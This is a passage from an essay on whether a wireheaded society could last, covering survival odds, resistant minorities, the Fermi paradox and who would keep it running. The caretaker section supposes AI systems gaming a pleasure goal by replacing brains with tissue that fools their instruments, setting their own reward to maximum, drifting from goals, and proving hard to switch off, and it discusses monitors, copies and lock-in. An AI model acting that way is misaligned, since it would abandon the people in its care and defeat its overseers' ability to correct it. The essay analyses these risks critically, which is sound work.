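
The impartial seeker has much more to do, because even if one mind can feel only so much pleasure, he can fill new places with more minds. Each mind at full pleasure would add as much to the total as the first. To make the total as large as possible, he would want to turn even planets into hedonium, also called utilitronium, which is hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Nobody knows how to make hedonium or whether it could exist, and whether it would be good depends on whether pleasure is all that matters.

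Turning inward would be a very poor strategy for him. Suppose he could settle every star he reached, and his ships spread in all directions at 1 per cent of the speed of light. After 10,000 years they would have covered a sphere 100 light years in radius. There are about four stars per thousand cubic light years near the Sun, so the sphere would contain roughly 17,000 stars, compared with one for a society that stayed at home. Doubling the time would multiply the number of stars by eight, if the density of stars stayed the same.

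The impartial seeker would not necessarily hurry to expand. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Nick Bostrom calculated that delaying space settlement means losing an enormous number of possible lives, but argued that a utilitarian should still put safety far ahead of speed. If the settled universe would last for billions of years, reducing the risk of losing it by one percentage point justifies a delay of more than ten million years. The impartial seeker would therefore start much as the far-sighted one does, by making sure that nothing could destroy him, and expand afterwards.

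The hedonium would only feel pleasure, while other machines or people gathered the material, made more hedonium and protected it. The workers might feel nothing, and the planner might never use an electrode himself if it would distract him, like the utilitarian who stays out of the experience machine to recruit others.

Many benevolent people would not go this far. Someone who wants everyone now alive to be happy has no reason to create new minds, and neither does someone who wants the highest average pleasure, once everyone has reached the maximum. Only people who want the most total pleasure, and who count the pleasure of minds that could be created, would have a reason to expand.

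This difference also bears on an old explanation for why astronomers have found no alien civilizations. According to The Conversation's essay on the history of wireheading, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem suggested in 1964 that technological civilizations might withdraw into their own pleasures. The biologist Gunther Stent made a similar suggestion at a 1971 conference on the search for extraterrestrials. That could explain the silence if the aliens wanted only immediate pleasure. But even one civilization that wanted the greatest total pleasure would have a motive to spread, so the explanation requires nearly all civilizations to want only immediate pleasure or to fail before they could travel.

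### Which motives would make people stop?

A society would stop doing everything else if its members cared only about the present, or discounted the future so heavily that the effect was the same. It would also stop if they stimulated themselves compulsively. A person whose electrode mainly increased wanting might press it all day without maximising pleasure over any period, and calculations about survival would not describe his behaviour.

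Far-sighted people could stop too, if they had a caretaker so reliable that nothing they did could lengthen their lives. They would want to check it carefully first, because their whole future would depend on it. People who sought pleasure impartially would stop only when no more matter or energy was within reach, or when a machine they trusted had taken over the expansion.

Real people are mixtures of these types, and most also want things other than pleasure. But they do discount the future. Shane Frederick, George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue reviewed the experiments in 2002 and found that estimated discount rates varied enormously but were mostly far above the 0.1 per cent at which the gamble on a million years stops being attractive. Those experiments mainly involved money and fairly short delays, so they are only a rough guide to how people would value extra centuries of life.

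Heavy stimulation might make people care even less about the future. In 1997 Gregory Madden and colleagues found that people dependent on opioids discounted future money more steeply than people who did not use drugs, and discounted future heroin even more steeply. The study cannot show whether drugs make people impatient or impatient people are more likely to take drugs. Portenoy's patient seems to have alternated between planning ahead, as when she asked her family to ration her stimulator, and thinking only of the moment.

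People who care only about the pleasure of the moment are probably rare, and people would have to change a great deal for a whole society to consist of them. Pleasure seekers who plan only for the far future are probably rare too, so Argonov's long campaign against ageing and asteroids is also unlikely to follow from the love of pleasure alone. A wireheaded population would more plausibly do enough to keep itself comfortable for the next few decades and neglect more distant dangers. It would come closest to stopping everything else if a caretaker also did the near-term work, because only members who planned very far ahead would then have any reason to act.

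## Would the state last from within?

A society that had settled into stimulation and left the work to a caretaker could still come out of it. People might tire of it, their children might refuse it, or a minority who never joined might come to outnumber everyone else. How long the state lasts depends on how likely these events are each year.

### How small the yearly chance must be

Let *p* now be the chance that a wireheaded society leaves the state in a given year, rather than a given century, whether by returning to ordinary life or by dying out. If *p* stays constant, the society lasts *n* years with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Its half-life, the time it has an even chance of lasting, is about 0.69/*p* years. If *p* is 0.1 per cent, the half-life is about 690 years. For a half-life of a million years, *p* has to be about 7 in 10 million.

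| Yearly chance of leaving | Half-life | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 years | Effectively none | Effectively none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 690 years | 1 in 22,000 | Effectively none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 years | 37 per cent | Effectively none |
| 7 in 10 million | 1 million years | 99 per cent | 50 per cent |

A society that lasted 690 years would seem stable to anyone living in it, but it would be far from an absorbing state. One series of essays claims that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. *Weak point in most important century*, a follow-up to the series, ranks this claim among the series' weakest and calls the original treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". For even odds of lasting one billion years, *p* would have to be about 7 in 10 billion.

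Nobody has estimated *p* for a wireheaded society, but *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates something similar, the yearly chance that the world changes so much that past trends stop applying. It adds 1.6 per cent for transformative AI, 0.3 per cent for some other major economic break and 0.08 per cent for extinction from other causes. The total of about 2 per cent gives a half-life of 34 years. The paper also derives a range of 0.05 to 0.7 per cent from forecasters' answers in a tournament on existential risk. The lowest figure gives a half-life of about 1,400 years, so the answer depends heavily on the method.

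The risks from separate causes add up, so the largest one matters most. If a wireheaded society cut its yearly risk of a fatal power failure to one in a million but still had a one in a thousand risk of a successful revolt, its total yearly risk would be at least one in a thousand.

The yearly chance of the state ending would probably also change over time. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) models how long technological civilizations last. It assumes that they end at a high rate while they face early dangers, then at a roughly constant rate, and finally at a falling one, for instance after they move from living bodies to artificial ones. The median lifetime is about 800 years, but a long tail of civilizations lasts more than a million. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, since astronomers have observed no other civilizations. A wireheaded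 society might follow a similar course, because leaving would be easiest in the early decades, while people still remembered how to live otherwise.

Uncertainty about *p*, the yearly chance of leaving the state, also makes a very long stay more likely than a single best guess would suggest. If *p* is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million, its average is about 1 in 2,000, and at that rate the state would have almost no chance of lasting a million years. With the uncertainty included, the chance is about 45 per cent, nearly all of it from the case where *p* is 1 in 10 million.

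### What would hold people in

People usually change how they live because something bothers them, and someone whose pleasure never dips has no complaint to act on. But if he is too content to escape danger, he would not stop someone from unplugging him either, and would object only after the pleasure had gone.

Fear of stopping could be a stronger reason to stay. Turchin and Denkenberger expect someone whose stimulation stops to crave it and suffer what they call "wireheading withdrawal". They also say that intense stimulation makes people less able to enjoy anything else, and that the memory of one very intense pleasure can act as a "beacon" that a person keeps pursuing, sometimes without realising it. People who left would then compare ordinary life with the best thing they had ever felt. Most of the evidence for this comes from drug users, so withdrawal from electrodes might be milder,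 but people could be afraid to leave even without knowing how bad it would be.

Leaving would also become harder as skills and institutions disappeared. If nobody trained as a surgeon or a farmer after the society settled in, the last people to qualify, at 25, would be 85 sixty years later. Anyone who left after that would have to learn from records, without teachers, courts or markets. Losing these skills would make a return to ordinary life less likely, but it would also make the society more likely to die out when something broke, so *p* might not fall overall.

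People also tend to protect the goals they already have. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that any sufficiently advanced AI system would do the same unless its designers explicitly counteracted the tendency. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) used the example of an agent that loves books. If a mutation or a malicious suggestion made it want to burn them, it would act against everything it now cares about, so it has a reason to guard its present goal. Similarly, someone who wants only pleasure will judge a proposal to return to ordinary life by the pleasure it would bring, and reject it.

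People tend to stay in whichever state they are already in, wireheaded or not. Reducing Suffering's *How likely is wireheading* explains that most people refuse the experience machine because, by their present values, they would be abandoning their families, friends and work. But someone hooked up anyway would not be troubled, because they would then believe that all was well.

Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent might have an odd goal that refers to its own stored goals, though he thinks designers would be unlikely to choose one. It might delete parts of its goals that take up a lot of storage and that it does not expect to use. Or it might acquire a taste for costly revenge so that its enemies would believe its threats. The exception for unused goals fits a wireheaded person best. After fifty years without farming, arguing or raising a child, such a person might lose any wish to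 do these things, and would then have no reason to return to ordinary life.

Whether a goal would keep people in the state also depends on what the goal refers to, as it did for the agents with the delusion box. Omohundro gives the example of a chess-playing robot that would raise its own count of wins without playing if its goal were a high count, but not if its goal were to win games. People who took up stimulation for pleasure would have no reason to leave while the pleasure lasted, but those who expected it to make them kinder or more productive, as some advocates promise, would have a reason to leave if it did not.

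Human beings are also less unified than the agents Omohundro describes. Portenoy's patient wanted her stimulator and also wanted her family to keep it from her. Omohundro says that irrationality in a whole system often comes from conflict between individually rational parts, and he expects a self-improving machine to find and remove such conflicts. A person cannot inspect and rewrite herself in that way, so her conflicts would persist, and in a calm moment she might ask someone to take the device away for good.

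### What would push people out

If the pleasure faded, people would have something to complain about again. There is little evidence on whether tolerance develops, but people who noticed the pleasure fading would probably turn up the current, and would think of leaving only when that stopped working.

The implants would fail much sooner than that. Turchin and Denkenberger note that the small electrodes a sophisticated implant would need degrade faster than large ones, losing contact with the tissue or killing the nerve cells around them. If implants lasted ten years on average, a tenth of the population would need a new one every year. At today's 3 per cent risk of a brain bleed per operation, a person who had eight operations over a lifetime would have a 22 per cent chance of at least one bleed. Each failure would also return someone to ordinary feeling for a while and give them a chance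 to reconsider, though while in withdrawal. Better materials might solve this. Turchin and Denkenberger mention the possibility of living nerve cells that grow into the right part of the brain and do not wear out.

Children pose a harder problem, because they are born with ordinary reward systems unless someone has altered their genes. A million years contains about 33,000 generations of 30 years. For a 50% chance that every generation joins, each one's chance of not joining must be at most about 1 in 48,000. Somebody also has to arrange for each child to join, and the parents most absorbed in their own stimulation would be the least likely to do it. An inherited change would make enrolment unnecessary, and very long lives would mean fewer generations.

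People who agreed that only pleasure matters could still disagree about how to set their devices. Some would want the maximum all the time and others would want it to vary, and far-sighted people would give up more pleasure for safety than people who cared only about the present. Tiny differences in where an electrode sits change its effect, so somebody would have to adjust each device individually. Whoever did this could reward or punish anyone, which would give people a reason to fight over the job.

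### When those who resist have more children

A few people would probably refuse the stimulation altogether. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that some minds might come to be driven less by reward and more by rules about what one ought to do, and that people's dopamine receptors differ in ways that affect how easily they become addicted. They expect natural selection to favour people who resist for either reason. The Reducing Suffering essay describes how evolution will eventually favour animals that do not find a drug very rewarding if the drug is common in their surroundings. People can inherit this kind of resistance to alcohol. Many people of East Asian descent carry a gene variant that makes drinking unpleasant, and they are much less likely to become alcoholics.

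Suppose that 0.1 per cent of the population resists, and that their numbers grow 1 per cent a year faster than everyone else's. There is then one resister for every 999 wireheaded people, and after *t* years the ratio is

1.01ᵗ / 999

The resisters become the majority when this ratio passes 1, after about 690 years. The match with the half-life above is a coincidence. An advantage of 1 per cent a year amounts to about 35 per cent over a 30-year generation, or roughly 2.8 children per woman against 2.1, so the resisters do not need enormous families. They would reach a majority just as quickly if their numbers held steady while the wireheaded population shrank by 1 per cent a year.

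The starting share matters little. If only one person in a million resisted, the takeover would take about 1,400 years instead of 690. The size of the advantage matters much more, since cutting it to 0.1 per cent a year would lengthen the 690-year takeover to about 6,900 years. Turchin and Denkenberger ask whether humanity would have enough time to adapt. Even at the faster rate, a society would have to survive several centuries of decline before it had enough resisters to run it.

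Selection works in this way only if people reproduce. Pearce argues that once medicine has ended ageing, births will be rare and carefully planned, and society will have to regulate them to keep the population at a level the planet can support. He concludes that the traits people choose for their children will spread, and he hopes these will include kindness. By the same reasoning, a taste for stimulation would persist if the people choosing wanted it to. Long lives would slow selection even without regulation. In a population of constant size where one person in 10,000 dies each year, resisters would need about 6,900 years to reach a majority even if every newborn became one.

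Regulation would not settle the matter permanently, though. A group that evaded the rules and had large families would have the full growth advantage, so the rules would have to hold everywhere for as long as the state lasted, and they would have their own yearly chance of failing.

Children must also tend to take after their parents. If refusal were a matter of luck or mood, resisters' children would be no more likely to resist than anyone else, and the resisters' share would stay at 0.1 per cent however many children they had. Upbringing can pass on refusal without genes, but only if most children stay. With the 1 per cent advantage, if a tenth of the resisters' children joined the wireheaded in each generation and never came back, the resisters' share would level off at about 61 per cent. If a fifth left, it would level off at just under a quarter, and if more than 26 per cent left, the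 resisters would dwindle.

A minority can keep enough of its children to sustain itself. The Amish, Christian groups in North America who refuse many modern technologies, have grown from roughly 5,000 or 6,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000 now, because they have large families and most of their children stay. But their neighbours buy their goods, treat them in hospital and protect them from crime. Resisters in a wireheaded society might not have such neighbours.

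Finally, the argument fails if someone enforces uniformity. A government that fitted every child with an implant, or stopped resisters from having children, would prevent natural selection from spreading resistance. Human officials might relent or change sides, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters. With such supporters, it argues, a world government with no rival states might keep its constitution for an extremely long time.

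### Uniform bliss and a society that is mostly wireheaded

A society with 0.1 per cent resisters still meets the definition of civilizational wireheading, since nearly everyone has joined, but it would stop doing so well before the resisters became a majority. In the example, they make up 10 per cent after about 470 years, and by then they would probably run whatever farms, hospitals and courts were left.

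Such a minority could act before it outnumbered the others. It could argue with wireheaded people, though people who feel perfect have little reason to listen. It could unplug them by force, but that would cause withdrawal and override their wishes. Raising the children of wireheaded parents looks easiest, because a child who has never used the device would not miss it.

A uniformly wireheaded society would have no outsiders to do any of this, so it would leave the state only if something failed or its members changed. Their children might still differ from one another. Unless everyone had the same number of children, more of the next generation would descend from the people whom stimulation disabled least, such as those who chose a lower setting and still liked looking after a baby. Over many generations, a uniform society that kept reproducing could drift towards something like Pearce's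 gradients without anyone deciding on it. Uniform bliss would be most likely to last if people hardly ever died, were never replaced by different people, and had machines or other people to look after them.

### Alien civilizations as a test

If societies usually end up in permanent bliss, societies on other planets should too. In *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2006) offered this as the answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has heard from aliens if intelligent life is common. He added an evolutionary mechanism to Lem's and Stent's earlier suggestions.

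Miller argues that evolved minds do not pursue survival and reproduction directly. They pursue cues that used to go with them, such as sweet tastes and attractive mates. Technology can supply these cues without aiding survival or reproduction, and Miller thinks it improves at this faster than any species can develop resistance. He calls the result the Great Temptation, and suspects that most intelligent species die out gradually as they devote more to their pleasures and less to their children.

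His evidence is slight. He points out that the leading patent holders of 2005 were mostly electronics firms such as IBM and Sony, and takes this as a sign that invention had moved from physical reality to entertainment. But engineers also use computer chips to design aircraft and run factories. He blames novels for smaller families, although birth rates fell for many other reasons. He is also writing about computer games and television, which fall well short of direct stimulation.

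The bigger problem for Miller's explanation is his own suggestion that inherited differences in personality might let some lineages resist. He thinks their descendants would value hard work, self-control and raising children. He also thinks that religious fundamentalists and opponents of consumerism are already resisting, and that they will inherit the Earth. If resisters take over, wireheading only delays a civilization. Miller himself reports the estimate that an intelligent species could colonize the galaxy in a few million years, so a delay of 700 or even 7,000 years would make almost no difference.

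Wireheading, then, could explain the silent sky only if nearly every lineage on every planet succumbed to it. Hanson (1998) argues in *The Great Filter* that, because the space around us appears to be dead, any given piece of dead matter must have an astronomically low chance of giving rise to life that expands and lasts. If a million civilizations had reached our level and only wireheading held them back, each could have no more than about a 7 in 10 million chance of escaping it, or at least one would more likely than not have spread. The calculation is the same as the one for lasting a million years, with civilizations in place of years. It assumes that civilizations succumb independently, which is reasonable for planets that have never been in contact.

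Addictions on Earth have come nowhere near that rate, since a large majority of people refuse even drugs they could easily get. A far better technique might win over more of them, but it would have to work on even the few with an inherited or religious aversion to it, on planet after planet. The sky would look just as empty if intelligent life hardly ever evolved, which Miller mentions as the other possible answer to Fermi's question. The empty sky is therefore very weak evidence that wireheading has become permanent anywhere.

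## Who keeps the machinery running?

Any wireheaded society that lasted would have to feed its people or sustain them some other way, treat their illnesses and protect them from accidents, because they would have stopped doing these things for themselves. It would also need energy, spare parts, and new people or hardware to replace what wore out. Energy is the easiest of these needs to meet, and keeping everything in repair is much harder.

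### What the population would need

A resting human body uses about 100 watts, as much as an old-fashioned light bulb. For 8 billion people, that comes to

8 billion × 100 watts = 0.8 terawatts

The world now uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (trillion watts), and everyone's food would provide energy at about 4 per cent of that rate. The Earth intercepts about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight, more than 200,000 times what human bodies need. The stimulators would add almost nothing to that need. If each drew a milliwatt, roughly what today's implants use, 8 billion of them would need 8 megawatts, less than one large offshore wind turbine can produce.

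Turning energy into food wastes most of it. At current yields, feeding everyone on wheat alone would take about 5 million square kilometres, a third of the world's cropland. Factories could instead grow edible bacteria on hydrogen, using electricity to split it from water. If a fifth of the electricity ended up as food energy, the factories would need 4 terawatts, slightly more than all the world's power stations now generate. The society would also need food reserves in case harvests failed, as they did across Europe and North America in 1816 after the Tambora volcano dimmed the sun. A year's food for 8 billion people is about 1.8 billion tonnes of grain, roughly 60 per cent of the world's current annual harvest.

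Labour would be a bigger problem. Nurses usually turn immobile patients about every two hours to prevent pressure sores. If people under stimulation lay still and each turn took five minutes, each resident would need an hour of work a day, or one full-time carer for every eight residents. A population of 8 billion would need a billion carers, not counting the people needed for cooking and medical care.

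Replacing implants every ten years would take 800 million operations a year, more than twice the total that surgeons perform now. At the infection rates that Turchin and Denkenberger give for present implants, 24 to 40 million of those patients would need further surgery. If people lived 80 years and the population stayed stable, someone would also have to raise the 100 million children born each year.

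Residents might not notice when something was wrong. Turchin and Denkenberger explain that the reward system normally makes food more rewarding when blood sugar is low, and that wireheading could damage this adjustment. A caretaker would then have to watch residents for hunger, thirst and injury, as Jo Cameron's doctors would have had to watch her to catch the damage to her hip in time.

### Four possible caretakers

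The residents could take turns looking after one another, or leave the work to a class of people who stayed sober. They could also rely on simple automation, which repeats fixed procedures, or on a general AI system that can handle new problems.

| Caretaker | Why it would continue | How it fails | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents in shifts | They want their own supply to continue | People skip shifts, and few gain much skill | Everyone, while on shift |
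| A sober class | Pay, duty, belief or power | Members join the residents or exploit them | Only the class itself |
| Simple automation | It has no motive and runs until it breaks | A fault its designers did not foresee | Nobody, unless someone still checks it |
| A general AI system | Whatever goal its training gave it | The goal is wrong, or its behaviour changes | People who stayed sober, or another AI system |

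Smart imagined people working a few hours a week. If 5.5 billion adults each worked five hours, they would supply about a fifth of the hours the world's workforce supplies now, and machines would have to cover the rest. Nearly everyone would regularly see the machinery with a clear head, so faults would be hard to hide. But at five hours a week, a surgeon would take 38 years to complete 10,000 hours of training. Some people would have to work much longer hours than others and would begin to form a separate class. The system also requires people to leave the switch when their shift starts, which Portenoy's patient could not have done reliably.

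Smart came close to describing a sober class in his half of Smart and Williams's book, where he imagined reducing humanity to just enough people to keep millions of placid sheep contented and safe from predators. He found this hard to accept, and used it to show where valuing every contented mind equally might lead. He also described an ambitious man whose discoveries let countless easygoing people live in comfort. That man works for scientific success and academic honours, but wireheaded people would not read his papers, award him a prize or produce anything to pay him with. The members of a sober class would have to honour one another, believe strongly in their work, or want the power that came with it.

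Qatar's citizens live largely on gas revenues, while foreigners, who make up nearly nine-tenths of the population, do most of the work. Until 2020 most of these workers could not change jobs without their employer's permission. Qatari citizens can set such terms because they control the police and the courts. Wireheaded residents would not control either, so their carers could change the terms whenever they liked.

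Simple automation would not want anything from the residents. Some machines last for decades unattended, but they usually need somebody who understands them when a part fails unexpectedly. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, was still working in 2024, but engineers had to move some of its code off a failed memory chip before it could send readable data again. Machines on Earth could repair one another only if they could also make every part they used, including parts for the machines that made the parts.

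E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) describes a society that can no longer maintain the machine it depends on. People live alone in underground rooms while the machine supplies everything they need. As it decays, they get used to bad air and spoiled music, and nobody understands the whole of it any more. Then the repair system breaks down too, and the underground population dies. Other people survive on the surface without the machine.

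A general AI system could diagnose faults its designers had never imagined and design new parts. It would not get tired or be tempted to join the residents. Of the four caretakers, it is the most likely to keep a whole population under constant stimulation for a very long time. Its reliability would depend on its goal and on whether anybody could correct it.

### Who would notice a failing caretaker?

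A resident at peak stimulation would report perfect satisfaction whether the water filters were clean or about to fail, so his reports would be useless for checking on the caretaker. If he could no longer read a gauge or follow an argument, he could not check on the caretaker in any other way.

Suppose the society tells an AI system to keep everyone at maximum pleasure using as few resources as possible. A brain uses about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what a resting body uses, so the system could cut food use by four-fifths by keeping only the brains alive. Later it might replace the brains with simpler tissue that gave the same reading on its instruments. Each change would satisfy the instruction as the system measured it, but the last one might leave nobody who felt anything.

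A caretaker could also drift away from its goal without trying to save money. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reports that AI agents stray from their objectives more often by failing to act than by acting. In its example, an agent told to return to a carbon-neutral goal neglects to sell its polluting stocks. People who depend on a caretaker would find such failures especially hard to notice, because a skipped inspection leaves no trace until something breaks.

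In 2026, AI agents left to run unattended for a long time tend to either finish well or go badly off course. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, concludes that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which will happen. Testers also have no agreed way to tell goal drift from sensible adaptation, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026).

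The caretaker might also wirehead itself. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a world-governing AI that learns to set its own reward to the maximum and stops doing useful work. The robots, transport and medical implants it controls would then probably halt or behave erratically. Residents who relied on it for water would survive about three days. An AI that wanted reward far into the future would have more reason to keep the power stations running, just as the agents with the delusion box had reason to protect themselves, but it would have no reason to keep the residents alive.

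An off switch would not solve the problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that an organisation with the legal right and the physical means to stop an AI system can still find it very hard to do so if it has no workable alternative. In a wireheaded society, testing the off switch would put everyone through withdrawal. The paper recommends maintaining independent fallback systems, people with the necessary skills, and rehearsed procedures for changing over.

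A wireheaded society could adopt a version of this. If one adult in a thousand were serving a sober year as an inspector at any time, there would be 5.5 million inspectors, and about 6 per cent of people would serve once in a 60-year adult life. Turchin and Denkenberger also mention Taylor's proposal that the law cap the level of stimulation and that devices switch off temporarily. She meant this to stop people from escalating, but regular breaks would also let residents see how they were living. However, the inspectors would have to want to go back to work, and they would have to retain their training through long periods in which nothing seemed wrong.

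People can leave decisions to a caretaker without losing control, as patients sensibly do with surgeons. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that deference is harmful when, for example, it distorts someone's view of reality or gives them values that are not authentically their own. A resident could pass that test by choosing a caretaker carefully and continuing to read the inspectors' reports, but not after losing the ability to understand them.

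### When institutions no longer need people

A caretaker could neglect its residents even if no single part of it had gone wrong. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to run. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who might refuse an order. If AI systems did all this work, institutions would lose much of their reason to look after people.

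Kulveit and colleagues' main present-day example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue. Because it depends less on taxes, it needs less cooperation from its citizens and can more easily ignore them. They apply the same reasoning to governments that tax AI companies and hand out the proceeds. Citizens would lose their economic influence over the state, which would gain influence over them.

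The process they describe is gradual, and people resist some of it. A wireheaded population would voluntarily give up its work and most of its purchases. It would want only a steady current and whatever kept it alive, and it could not strike or boycott to demand either.

Kulveit and colleagues think that people might at first remain rich while losing influence. In a more extreme case, AI companies would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and markets would stop maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive. Intellectual work would be cheap, however, so people might have all the engaging virtual worlds and pleasurable drugs they wanted while running short of food.

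Some rentier states treat their citizens well. Several Gulf monarchies, for example, provide free health care and well-paid government jobs. Their rulers have reasons to share the wealth, including family ties, religion and fear of revolt, but people under constant stimulation could not threaten a revolt. Keeping them alive would also take few resources. If the economy grew until it used ten times as much energy as it does now, their food would contain only 0.4 per cent of that energy, so a caretaker with even a slight preference for keeping them alive could spare the resources to do it.

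The strongest reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that engineers could give an AI caretaker the goal of looking after people, so it would need no incentive to do so. They answer that whole systems can drift away from human interests even while each AI in them does what it was told. Separate AIs running the farms, the power grid and the hospitals might each make reasonable savings that together left no reserves for a bad year. This is a good objection to relying on many narrow caretakers. It has less force against a single system responsible for everything, but such a system would be more dangerous if it failed. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes an argument about incentives and gives no probability that any of this will happen.

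Skills might start to disappear before a society settled into stimulation. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in abilities they think AI will soon take over. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that experts who can foresee distant risks leave institutions that keep interrupting their work with urgent problems. A society that planned to train sober inspectors would have to start before its members lost interest.

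### Could a caretaker keep the same goal for a million years?

Human institutions change because their members die, successors see things differently, and each generation reinterprets the old rules. In "AGI and Lock-in" (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the mental work people can do, could remove these causes of change. They claim that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals almost perfectly, and to build institutions that pursue those goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

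In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use AGI to enforce a constitution. The power writes the constitution and trains an AGI to understand it and want to enforce it. It gives the AGI control over the police and the armed forces, or makes all of their machines obey the constitution. It also stores copies of the AGI in many places. From time to time it reloads the original and asks it whether the versions now at work, which have learned and changed, are still following the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

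Copying is the most convincing part of the argument. Suppose there are ten copies, each with a 1 per cent chance of destruction in any year, and engineers replace lost copies before the next year begins. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in one year is

0.01¹⁰ = 1 in 100 billion billion

and even over a billion years the total risk is only 1 in 100 billion. Small errors in the data are also easy to correct by comparing copies and going with the majority. But ten identical copies share any flaw in the original. If one event in a million years reached all of them, such as a computer virus or a mistaken order, the system would have an even chance of lasting only about 690,000 years.

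Enforcement would be unusually easy in a wireheaded society. MacAskill argues that a future dictatorship might not need to spy on its citizens if it had designed them to approve of it. People who wanted only stimulation, and had it, would have almost as little reason to resist. The main threats would be natural disasters and people who had refused to join.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's conclusion depends on assumptions that nobody can yet check. Engineers would have to be able to build AGI and give it the goal they intended. Most of the world's economic and military power would have to back the institution, or one power would have to dominate the rest. The institution would also have to be able to withstand every serious outside threat. They argue about what would be possible and give no reason to expect the founders to choose wireheading.

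*Agent Drift* (2026) points out that an AI agent's behaviour can drift even when its weights, the stored numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. The drift comes from the text agents accumulate and the memory they share, so perfect copies of the weights would not guarantee the same behaviour. Reloading the original agent would clear its memory, but it would then have to learn what had happened from records kept by the versions it was supposed to check.

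*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could guarantee that its AI systems would not help it trample on other states. Because an AI system may help to build its successor, each system would have to refuse to build one without the same guarantee. If each handover had a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving the guarantee, the guarantee would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand handovers. A caretaker could avoid this risk by running the original system on new hardware for ever, but the old system would then have to deal with new problems. *Demonstrating Restraint* also warns that making a system's goals impossible to change would remove a way to correct mistakes.

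Letting the caretaker's goals adapt might not help either. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use mathematical models of a population that often uses AI, and warn that AI systems could lock in values if they do not adapt as people's values change. But an adaptive caretaker in a wireheaded society would learn that its residents wanted to continue, a wish the stimulation itself had produced. It could therefore keep people wireheaded, just as a caretaker with fixed goals could by preserving the founders' wishes.

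The founders might not need to guarantee a million years at the start. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the way a short period of entrenchment can turn into a longer one. A caretaker that was safe for a century might use the time to make itself safe for the next two. If its chance of failing were 10 per cent in the first century and halved every century after that, the chance that it would ever fail would be about 19 per cent. The chance stays that low only if the risk keeps falling, which it might not do once the caretaker had removed the dangers it understood.

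*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI might let people make strongly binding commitments that last indefinitely. Founders could use such commitments to keep a way out. They could require the caretaker to bring everyone back to ordinary life for one year in every fifty, wait until withdrawal had passed, and then ask whether they wanted to resume the stimulation. People could also use that year to repair what the caretaker had neglected, though it would be expensive, and many would probably ask to resume early.

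### Would the caretakers be wronged?

A sober class could do its work willingly and live well. A class raised from birth to like serving, as the lower castes are in *Brave New World*, would be harder to defend. The same question arises for an AI caretaker if it is sentient, meaning that it can have experiences that feel good or bad. Nobody has a reliable test for sentience. If every resident had a sentient AI attendant, there would be as many attendants as residents, and their interests could matter as much as the residents' own.

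*Against Coercion* (2026) criticises training an AI system to follow a written constitution. It argues that a system able to respond to reasons would experience such rules as outside constraints, because they are backed by the threat of changing its weights. It expresses the hope that AI systems could instead come to share values such as happiness and creativity, and that people would accept them as agents. The charge of coercion seems stronger when somebody retrains a system that already has wants than when its first training gives it those wants, much as upbringing does for a child.

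To make a caretaker last, the society would have to correct any working version that changed too much or replace it with the original. *Against Coercion* compares AI systems to people, who remain responsible agents even as their brains change, because the changes come from within. If the caretaker were sentient, the procedure that kept it reliable for a million years would also prevent it from ever changing in this way.

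Engineers might try to avoid the problem by making the caretaker love its work. In 2020 the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued against designing AI systems with human-like minds to be cheerfully subservient, because such systems would not value themselves properly. A hedonist would probably disagree, since on that view a caretaker that enjoyed every moment would have everything that matters.

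Residents who hold that view would still have to explain why the caretaker should not be stimulated as they are. Constant peak stimulation could stop it from caring about its work, so it would need something like Pearce's gradients, in which doing the job well felt better than doing it badly. If the residents could make an active life that pleasant for the caretaker, they might ask whether they could have had one too.

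## Is such a life good for those who live it?

Whether the residents have missed anything by not leading that active life depends on what makes a life good for the person who lives it. Parfit (1984) sorted the answers into three kinds in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. Hedonists hold that the best life is the happiest one. Desire theorists hold that it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and love, are good for people whether or not they want them.

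### The hedonist's argument

Hedonism provides the most direct argument for wireheading:

1. Only pleasant experience is good for a person in itself, and only unpleasant experience is bad.
2. The value of a pleasure depends only on how intense it is and how long it lasts.
3. A person under peak stimulation has more pleasure, counting both intensity and duration, than he could get in any other way.
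4. So peak stimulation gives him the best life he could have.

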